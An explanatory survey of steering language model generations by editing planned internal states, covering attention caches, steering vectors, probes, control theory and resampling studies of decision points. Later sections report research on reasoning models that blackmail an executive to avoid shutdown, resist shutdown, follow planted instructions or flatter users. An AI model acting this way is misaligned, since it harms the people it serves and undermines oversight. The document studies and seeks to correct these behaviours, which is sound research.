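# Steering long generations by intervening on planned internal states

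## Background on text generation, activation edits and control theory

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but some models represent a word well before they write it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of Claude that was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found the concept of a rabbit active inside the model before it had written any of the second line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the same plan in the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

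Suppose an overseer, a person or program with the authority to correct the model, wants the couplet to end on a different word. The overseer can rewrite the prompt before the model starts, reject the finished line and ask for another, or retrain the model, at some expense, to avoid mentioning rabbits. The overseer can also wait for the line break, alter the internal representation of "rabbit" there, and let the model write towards the new ending. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the ways of controlling a model by whether they act on its input, its weights or its internal activations.

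For a couplet, it hardly matters whether an overseer intervenes early or waits for the finished text, because rejecting a line discards only a few words. In a long report or mathematical argument, waiting may mean discarding everything after a mistake. Intervening early can avoid this, but the overseer needs to know whether the correction still holds many paragraphs later.

### How a model writes a token and what it stores

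At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The model repeats this computation on the longer text with the same weights.

Inside one step, the computation passes through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, 64 in OLMo-2-32B. Each layer hands the next a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, and this vector is the token's activation at that layer. Write h(i, ℓ) for the activation of token i as it enters layer ℓ. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give the standard equations, which in this notation are:

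m(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + Attention(h(1, ℓ), …, h(i, ℓ))

h(i, ℓ + 1) = m(i, ℓ) + MLP(m(i, ℓ))

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Only the attention term brings in information from other tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, gives better matches larger weights, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values.

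The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it can compute attention for a new token without processing the earlier ones again (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*). Engineers call this store the key-value cache or KV cache; here we call it the attention cache. Some designs store less. In Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, 24 of the 32 layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing list of keys and values.

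A brief intervention can have a lasting effect because of the cache. If an overseer changes the activation of the line-break token as it enters layer 20, the token's cached keys and values change at layers 20 and above but not at lower layers. Every later token that attends to the line break then uses the altered entries, so the change can affect later text without another intervention.

### The two routes from an edit to later text

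An edit, meaning any deliberate change to an activation during generation, can affect later text in two ways. It may change the words the model writes next, which become context for everything after them. It also leaves altered entries in the attention cache, which can influence later tokens even if the visible words are the same.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated the two routes by experiment. They studied AI welfare, not planning, but the design also applies to planning. A model wrote six short passages about each of two meaningless places with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While it dealt with one zone, the researchers added a vector associated with pleasant or unpleasant states to its activations. They then switched the vector off, asked the model to choose a zone, and compared the log probabilities of the two names.

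To isolate the effect of the words, they ran the same transcript through the model again without the vector, which rebuilt the cache from the text alone. The model still tended to choose the zone with the more pleasant descriptions. This tendency was generally stronger with the original cache, and the difference measures the cache's own contribution. In a further test, the model wrote all the passages without the vector, and the researchers added it only while rebuilding the cache. The model's choice still changed with the strength of the vector, even though the visible text was identical across conditions. They found a robust cache effect in five of seven open-weight models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. A negative vector applied during the rebuilding could also reverse the preference created by positive text, so an overseer who sees that the wording has improved cannot assume that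 the cached states have changed to match.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained models to adopt new habits and skills, then let the original models generate from the trained models' caches. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly did not. This suggests that an altered cache can direct a model towards something it can already do, but is a poor way to give it an ability it lacks.

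Many experiments do not separate the two routes. Zhu and Zhu edited only the last token of a prompt, after which the model wrote "Sorry" and refused the request with no further intervention. Either the altered cache entries or the word "Sorry" could have sustained the refusal, and Zhu and Zhu state that their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering vectors and probes

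The vector in the zone experiment is a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. The usual recipe takes the mean activation over texts that show the behaviour and subtracts the mean over texts that do not. If v is the resulting vector and h the activation at the chosen layer, the edit is

h′ = h + αv

where the multiplier α is the strength. With vectors of only two numbers, means of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give v = (2, 0), and an edit of strength 0.5 would turn the activation (0, 4) into (1, 4). A negative α pushes the other way.

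Berg and Kaiser built their steering vector from 224 short passages about pleasant states such as relief and serenity and 224 about unpleasant ones such as dread. A plain difference of means picks up anything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, so they also removed the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages varied most. They set the steering strength relative to the typical length of an activation vector and capped it at the point where the model still produced coherent text. According to Belitsky and colleagues, researchers commonly choose both the layer and the strength by trying a grid of combinations.

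A steering vector for politeness is the same whatever the model is writing. To change "rabbit" to another rhyme, however, the overseer needs to know what this model has planned for this line. That plan can be detected with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the coming line will end in a given rhyme.

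An accurate probe may not show where to intervene, because an activation can contain information that the model does not use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore applies a stricter test to couplets by replacing the activation with one from a run aimed at another rhyme and checking whether the rhyme changes. Results vary between models. In the open models examined in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), steering at the line break changed how the next line began but not its rhyme. Similarly, in an exploratory test of step-by-step reasoning in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping activations often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The test did not set in advance the size of effect it could rule out, so it does not prove that the final answer was insensitive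 to the swap.

Here, "planned state" means only an activation that represents content the model has not yet written and also influences whether the model writes it. A planning point is a position in the text, such as a line or paragraph break, where an overseer can read and change a planned state.

One alternative to activation edits is an output filter, a separate check that reads generated text and blocks it, stops generation or has the model write it again. The filter does not edit the model's activations or weights.

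Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, using either example answers or a reward for good answers. The new weights affect every text the model writes, including texts that would have needed no correction.

### Control vocabulary, with a thermostat

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a changing system near a target. For example, a unit that can both heat and cool might have to bring a room from 16 degrees to 20 and keep it comfortable for an evening. The room's temperature is the state, and the heat that the unit adds or removes is the input. A disturbance is anything else that changes the state, such as an open window. The horizon is the period over which the state has to stay near the target, which here is the evening.

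A timer that runs a heating and cooling unit for an hour at six o'clock works in open loop, because it applies a preset correction without measuring the result. A thermostat works in closed loop, or feedback, because it measures the temperature and sets each correction from the remaining error. The gain is the size of the correction per degree of error. If the target is 20 degrees, a gain of 0.5 takes the room from 16 to 18, then 19, then 19.5. With a gain of 2.5, the room goes from 16 to 26, then 11, then 33.5, so the error grows with every correction. Here each correction multiplies the error by one minus the gain, so the error shrinks only if the gain is between 0 and 2. A system is stable if deviations stay bounded or shrink.

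A stable system can still settle away from its target. If the open window cools the room by one degree per step, a gain of 0.5 holds the room at 18 degrees instead of the target 20, because the correction at 18 degrees only cancels the heat loss. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret common steering methods as proportional controllers of this kind and add terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

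The same words apply to a model that is generating text:

| Term | Room | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature | The text so far, with its attention cache |
| Input | Heat added or removed | An edit to an activation |
| Disturbance | Open window | An unlucky sampled token, or misleading material in the context |
| Horizon | One evening | The number of later tokens, sentences or paragraphs over which the edit should work |
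| Open loop | Timer | A steering vector at preset strength, with no check on its effect |
| Closed loop | Thermostat | A probe reading at each planning point, with the strength set from the remaining error |
| Gain | Correction per degree of error | Size of the edit per unit of error in the probe reading |
| Stability | Temperature errors stay bounded or shrink | Departures from the intended content stay bounded or shrink as the text grows |

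The comparison with a thermostat is loose in places. A thermometer measures the temperature that the thermostat controls, whereas a probe gives an estimate that may be wrong, especially when an edit has pushed the activations away from the probe's training data. Once a room is warm, the earlier cold makes no difference, but a wrong sentence stays in the context and the cache until someone removes it. It can make later mistakes more likely or larger, which is called compounding error. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes ordinary token-by-token generation as open loop because the model commits to each token locally, with no feedback on how the whole text turns out.

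### Layers and paragraphs

In a language model, "later" can mean a higher layer in the computation of the same token (the depth axis) or a later token, sentence or paragraph (the generation axis). Amo Alonso and Pavone treat these as separate dynamical systems, one nested in the other. On the depth axis, the state is the activation, each step is one layer, and the horizon is the number of layers. On the generation axis, the state is the growing text, and each step requires a full pass through the layers followed by the choice of a token. In Belitsky and colleagues' terms, an activation edit spreads vertically through the remaining layers and horizontally into future tokens, and repeating it at every token can make its effects accumulate until the text deteriorates.

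Most mathematical guarantees for activation edits apply across the layers of a single forward pass. A controller might, for example, correct the activation at each layer so that a probe reading stays inside a chosen band up to the last layer. Once the pass ends, the decoding rule samples a token, the context changes, and the next pass starts from a state that the guarantee did not cover. Even a very reliable bound is less likely to hold throughout a longer text. If it held with probability 0.999 at each token, independently, it would have about a 37% chance of holding for all 1,000 tokens of a passage.

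Even a bound that never failed would not guarantee many of the properties an overseer cares about, because those properties do not belong to any single activation. Every token of a proof can score as careful and formal even if the proof's conclusion is false. To control the conclusion, the overseer has to plan over the rest of the text, because each edit changes the text that all later edits act on. The controllers that Amo Alonso and Pavone survey do not yet combine control across layers with control across the text. Their designers built and tested each one on only one of these axes, and a controller that works across layers does not account for another that may be operating across the text.

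## Evidence that language models plan ahead internally

An overseer can redirect a model's text through its planned states only if the model has such states and uses them. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether it does. On the loosest definition, a model has planned something if a decoder can recover it from an activation before the model writes it. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *ParaScopes* because it avoids arguments about how the plan works inside the model. The definition's main weakness, they note, is that a complex enough probe may infer a plan from correlations when the model has none.

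Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show why a probe's ability to predict a later token doesn't prove planning. In their example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict from the activation at "6" that "12" will appear three numbers later, but the model doesn't need to plan "12" in advance, because each number follows from the one before.

### Two causal tests

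Hanna and Ameisen instead set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept somewhere beyond the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for that word or concept. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

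A planned state meets the first condition by definition. An overseer has reason to care about the second too, because an edit that changes only the final word can leave that word at the end of a sentence written for a different one.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned similar ideas into a semi-automatic procedure. They work with features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many directions. Only a few directions are active at once, and ideally each stands for one concept. A feature counts as a plan for a later token y if it passes two tests:

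- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores over the vocabulary, y is among the highest-scoring tokens.
- **Precursor influence.** The researchers steer against the feature's direction and let the model write on. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and y has to change, and y has to disappear from the text.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature promotes y but has an effect only immediately before y. They do not classify cases where y already appears in the prompt or the edited text is nonsense.

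Precursor influence shows that the text depended on the feature, but not that the words in between were leading up to y. A merely disruptive edit could also change the next few words and keep y from appearing. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition is harder to meet because it requires the earlier words to suit the later one.

### Rhyming couplets in Claude and in open models

The couplet about the carrot became the standard test case after Anthropic's researchers intervened on it in 2025. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features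 for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed the features in the others, or the model may not have planned those poems.

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments because Claude's weights are not public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ing". To make a steering vector, they took the difference between the mean activations for two families and multiplied it by 1.5. They then added the vector to a single token at the end of the first line. Adding it to the last word made second lines switch to the new family in every model, and in all but the weakest rhymers this happened about as often as the unedited model rhymed correctly.

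Maar and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit it. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. If a line prepares for its rhyme, as "bathed in a golden" does for "light", the new word should belong to the same rhyme family. Ordinary second lines led to the right rhyme family more often than chance in all 23 models, and steered lines did about as well. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting from models with 1 billion parameters.

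Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate one of the model's MLPs. Their simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" has to come before "accountant". The 14B model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Deleting the features for the coming noun made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong. This is backward planning, but only across one intervening word.

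In the couplet test, the models completed 985 first lines. At the end of each first line, the researchers reversed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a fair result given that even the 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time without the edit.

The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens each edited line shared with the original before the two diverged, and compared this with the divergence that random sampling alone produces. The edit changed the line no more than sampling did in the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but it changed the line more in the 8B and 14B models, even when the model always chose its most probable token.

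However, the new words did not clearly lead up to the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and edited lines and let the model finish them with the edit still active. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Their analysis of the model's internal features suggests that this is because Qwen3 usually starts the second line with little planning, and certain features make it attend back to the first line for the rhyme sound only near the end.

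Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues. A difference of means includes everything that separates two rhyme families on average. Hanna and Ameisen edited only the features selected by a rule of thumb, which they say misses many relevant ones. Maar and colleagues' test also removes the first line, so it may pick up slight hints in the wording that have little effect when that line is present. Under either explanation, an overseer can often change which rhyme a model reaches, but cannot count on a small model to rewrite the line so that the rhyme fits.

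### The line break as a planning point

Most of the successful edits in open models changed the activation of the last word of the first line, and these edits could have worked without any planning. If that word is "wing", for example, a model might write the second line freely and attend to "wing" only when it reaches the rhyme. Changing the activation of "wing" would then still change the rhyme. The line break contains no rhyme word, so an effect there means that the model has copied information forward and uses the copy. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

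Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions across Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word that would end the second line of a couplet. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break was clearly more accurate than one at the first token of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses from word frequency. The rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, so the couplet probes were detecting something absent from most text.

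Researchers tested whether the models used this information by swapping in activations from a line with a different ending, such as "fear" in place of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they swapped the activations in all layers at one position.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
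| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Swapping one layer at a time showed where the information moved. In the early layers of this 62-layer model, a swap at the last word was highly effective. Around layer 30, its effect dropped sharply while the effect at the line break rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff, and the last word remained the effective position at every layer.

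Ma and Rui traced the handoff from the last word to the line break to a few attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer. They ranked the heads by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. In the top three, at least 95% of the attention went to that word. They then ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation swapped, recorded each head's output at the line break, and inserted these outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. Inserting the outputs of five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, redirected the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

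In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that may be the other half of such a mechanism. These heads read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In the four couplets examined, setting only these heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice of the next words.

The evidence for the handoff comes from five pairs of first lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui's cross-check with steering vectors used many more lines and showed the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at Gemma-3-27B's line break across layers 30 to 40. They leave open whether the unedited model gets its plan from the line break or whether the state there matters only when someone replaces it. That state could also encode the sound of the first line's last word rather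 than a specific word chosen for the second line.

These doubts matter more for a theory of planning than for an overseer, who would insert a different state anyway. Choosing where to edit is a more practical difficulty. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but editing them there has almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, an edit at the last word works in the early layers, while an edit at the line break works only from around layer 30.

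### Plans and competing plans in code

When Nainani and colleagues ran their procedure on the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and no feature passed both tests. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so this model improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to plan its rhyme for the same couplet.

The same model did plan in some short programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python has index 1. The model wrote a comma eight tokens before the "1", and a feature promoting "1" was already active just before it wrote that comma. With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never specified the second element, and failed the task's tests. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, the procedure identified planning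 in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had two competing plans for a formula. One led to a "2" that the correct formula needed, and the other led to a minus sign that made it wrong. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. This is a small example of what an overseer would want to do, although the researchers already knew the right answer and which later token to suppress.

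### How far ahead plans reach

Couplets and lines of code fix the distance to the planned word in advance. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how the link between early computation and later output changes with distance. They trained small models of the GPT-3 Small type on artificial tasks. A second network compressed all the activations below the final layer for the prompt into a single code, A. Another compressed the final-layer activation at a later token, from which the model chooses its next word, into a code B. They then computed the mutual information between the two codes:

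I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the codes are independent. If A and B each take two equally likely values and always match, it is one bit.

In one task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar in which each token depends mostly on its neighbours. Mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections of a small network in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Mutual information did not fall steadily in this task. On short paths with two intermediate points, the computation before the first output was more informative about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the point next to the goal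 is less uncertain, and compare the pattern to a person working backwards from the goal.

Each network had two correct paths and one decoy. Even when the model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations shared six to eight times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths the ratio fell to between 1.4 and 1.9. If larger models also keep alternatives available, suppressing one plan may lead the model to use another, as when Claude replaced "rabbit" with "habit".

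Mutual information measures statistical association, so these results do not show that the model used the early information, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat it as a direct measure of planning. The results do suggest that a given model has no single planning horizon. For the same architecture, the horizon was a few tokens in one task and extended to the end of the answer in another. However, the paths were at most six points long.

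### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about entire answers. They took activations from the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, and trained small probes to predict six properties of the coming answer:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
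- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

All six properties were predictable above chance. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85 on prompts from the same dataset and 0.64 on prompts from another. Within a model family, predictions were better for larger models. Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for story animals and correct answers at successive points during generation. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, so the middle of an answer would be a poor place to read such a property.

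Some of these predictions may not require a plan. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe that detects the type of request will predict length quite well. Similarly, a probe may predict errors by detecting hard questions. Dong and colleagues leave to future work whether the representations influence what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They repeated the probing and got similar accuracy for Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all activations at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The swap left the earlier tokens untouched, so the model could still have used information about the animal from them. Even so, the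 last token, where the probe worked, was not a useful place to edit.

### Plans for a paragraph

All the successful edits so far concern a rhyme, a noun or a token in a short program. Someone overseeing a long report would need to change something larger, such as the subject or argument of the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues used two decoders to study what Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct represents at a paragraph break. The first copies the break's activations into an otherwise empty prompt, and the model writes from there. The second linearly maps the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate model turns into text.

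They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written. Text generated from an empty prompt scored 0.20, the copied activations 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Paragraphs the model rewrote with the full context scored 0.82. An empty prompt plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the break carried about as much usable information as those five tokens. Most of this information concerned the subject. The linear map found at least a related subject area in 76% of cases, but it recovered details with some supporting facts in only 3%, compared with 15% for the copied activations.

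Decoding an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt worked less well. The decoded outline's subject matched the real outline's at least moderately in 54% of cases, but the two shared at least minimal detail in only 24%.

The information also appeared late. In Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues applied the first decoder to tokens around the break between two paragraphs on unrelated topics. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity of the decoder's output to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. An overseer using this method would therefore have learned almost nothing about the next paragraph before the break. Both models are small, and larger ones may encode information about the next paragraph earlier.

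The experiments with copied activations come closest to a causal test for paragraphs. In a further experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues used prompts that asked for a paragraph about house cleaning and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks, and mixed layers from the two versions. The layers roughly 60% to 80% of the way through the model most influenced which topic the copy wrote about. The state at a paragraph break can therefore set the topic when the model has no other context. In a real document, the model can also attend to the original instructions and everything it has written since, either of which may return it to the old topic. The *ParaScopes* experiments did not edit a paragraph break with that context in place.

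## Predicting where a generation is heading and finding its decision points

The conclusion of a long answer can depend on a sentence anywhere in it, whereas a rhyme has a fixed place at the end of a line. An overseer who wants a different conclusion has to intervene while the model could still reach one, so they need to know how likely each outcome is at each point in the text.

Researchers estimate these probabilities by resampling. They cut a finished response after a sentence, have the model complete it many times from there, and count the outcomes. Let B(r) be 1 if a completed response r shows the outcome of interest and 0 if it does not. With M completions r₁, …, r_M of the text up to sentence k, the estimated probability is

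p(k) = [B(r₁) + … + B(r_M)] / M

A decision point is a sentence after which the probability of a given final outcome shifts sharply. For example, sentence 12 is a decision point if 7 of 10 completions are correct when sampled after sentence 11, but only 1 of 10 is correct when sampled after sentence 12. With so few completions, a smaller shift could easily be chance, because the standard error of an estimate from ten completions is 16 percentage points when the true probability is 50%.

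### Words and sentences that change the outcome

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) sampled alternative continuations at every token of GPT-3.5's responses. At each position, they tried the original token and each alternative that the model gave at least 5% probability, sampling 30 completions for each. They then used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. They found at least one change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 27% to 43% of responses to mathematics and knowledge questions, but in only 7% of short stories and none of the responses about coin flips.

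In one response about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. In another response, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket. Analysing a single response this way took about a million tokens.

Sentences are cheaper to study because there are fewer of them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examined 20 responses to hard mathematics problems from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, the researchers compared the answers from 100 completions that kept S with those from 100 completions in which the model wrote something else at that point. They counted only replacements that differed in meaning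 from S:

importance(S) = D_KL [ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five hexadecimal digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. This overlooks a leading zero, and the expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, although the model did not reach the correct answer, 19, until many sentences later.

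Bogdan and colleagues also tried a quicker method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence started. Across the responses, it gave the highest scores to calculations rather than plans. An overseer relying on this method could therefore overlook the sentence that led to the calculation.

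Deleting an important sentence may not remove its idea, since the model can write the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until an idea stayed out of the text, and called the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant faces shutdown and finds compromising emails about the executive responsible. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect.

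Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or naming an alternative. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had little effect on the final decision. The models often continued as if these sentences were absent, or soon wrote something that overrode them. Sentences with the desired meaning that the model itself had produced at that point worked much better, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail.

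### When the outcome is no longer open

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find when a reasoning model settles on its answer. They call the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In 3,119 responses from gpt-oss-20b, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

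In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems, the text before the boundary affected the answer more than the text after it. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. The later text often contained hesitation and rechecking that had little influence on the answer, so an overseer cannot take "Wait" or "let me check" as a sign that the answer is still undecided.

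These results apply only to responses in which reasoning made a large difference, because Scalena and colleagues excluded those where it raised confidence by less than 0.5. Forced answers also show when an answer becomes available, which may be well after a planning sentence has made it likely. The boundary is therefore better treated as a late limit for intervention than as the best time to intervene.

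*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activation edits lose their effect once the outcome is settled. Llama-3.2-3B had to work out the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but the model wrote "loss" at token 114 and concluded that the answer was a 3% loss. The researchers added a steering vector for the correct answer, starting at different tokens and continuing to the end. Steering worked relatively well if it began before "loss" but almost never worked if it began afterwards. Across starting points, success correlated with the probability that the unedited model would still reach the desired answer (R = 0.57 for this example and 0.64 on average over four examples).

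Four examples from one small model are weak evidence. The steering vector also came from activations near the end of responses, where the text probably already contained the answer, so a vector built from earlier states might behave differently. Still, the result fits the resampling experiments, in which the words already written make some outcomes much harder to reach.

Some outcomes have no single decision point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied increasingly long portions of the reasoning into prompts without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many sentences, so correcting any one of them would probably have left most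 of the bias.

### Uncertain outcomes in six behaviours

Mathematics problems have a correct answer, but an overseer may care more about whether a model will comply with a harmful request or flatter a user. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, resampled such behaviours in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. Three of their six behaviours came from multiple-choice questions:

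- preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one
- seeking wealth
- resisting shutdown

In the other three, the model wrote freely:

- complying with a harmful request
- following an instruction that someone had planted in the material it was processing
- telling users they were in the right when human readers had agreed they were in the wrong

The researchers first sampled ten responses to each prompt and called the model uncertain if the responses did not all show the same behaviour. Between 23% and 88% of prompts gave mixed results, depending on the model and the behaviour. For these prompts, the model settles the outcome while it reasons. Where all ten responses agreed, the researchers treated the outcome as effectively decided before the reasoning begins, though ten samples can miss a rare alternative.

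They then cut each response after every sentence and sampled ten completions per cut (30 for the DeepSeek model, according to the appendix). In one example, the DeepSeek model had a 70% chance of complying with a harmful request when its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance when it began "Alright, so I need to". With 30 completions, each figure has a standard error of 8 or 9 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The example doesn't show that "Okay" generally makes a model more compliant, but it does show that the odds can shift before there is any dangerous content for a filter to detect.

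Resampling one behaviour in one model took between 4 and 40 hours on one to four data-centre GPUs. That is practical for studying a failure afterwards, but an overseer who wants to intervene during generation needs a faster estimate.

### Estimating the outcome from activations

Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the probability of an outcome from the model's activations. They recorded the activation at the end of each sentence, from a middle or later layer, and paired it with the outcome probability from resampling. For each behaviour, they trained the probes on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others.

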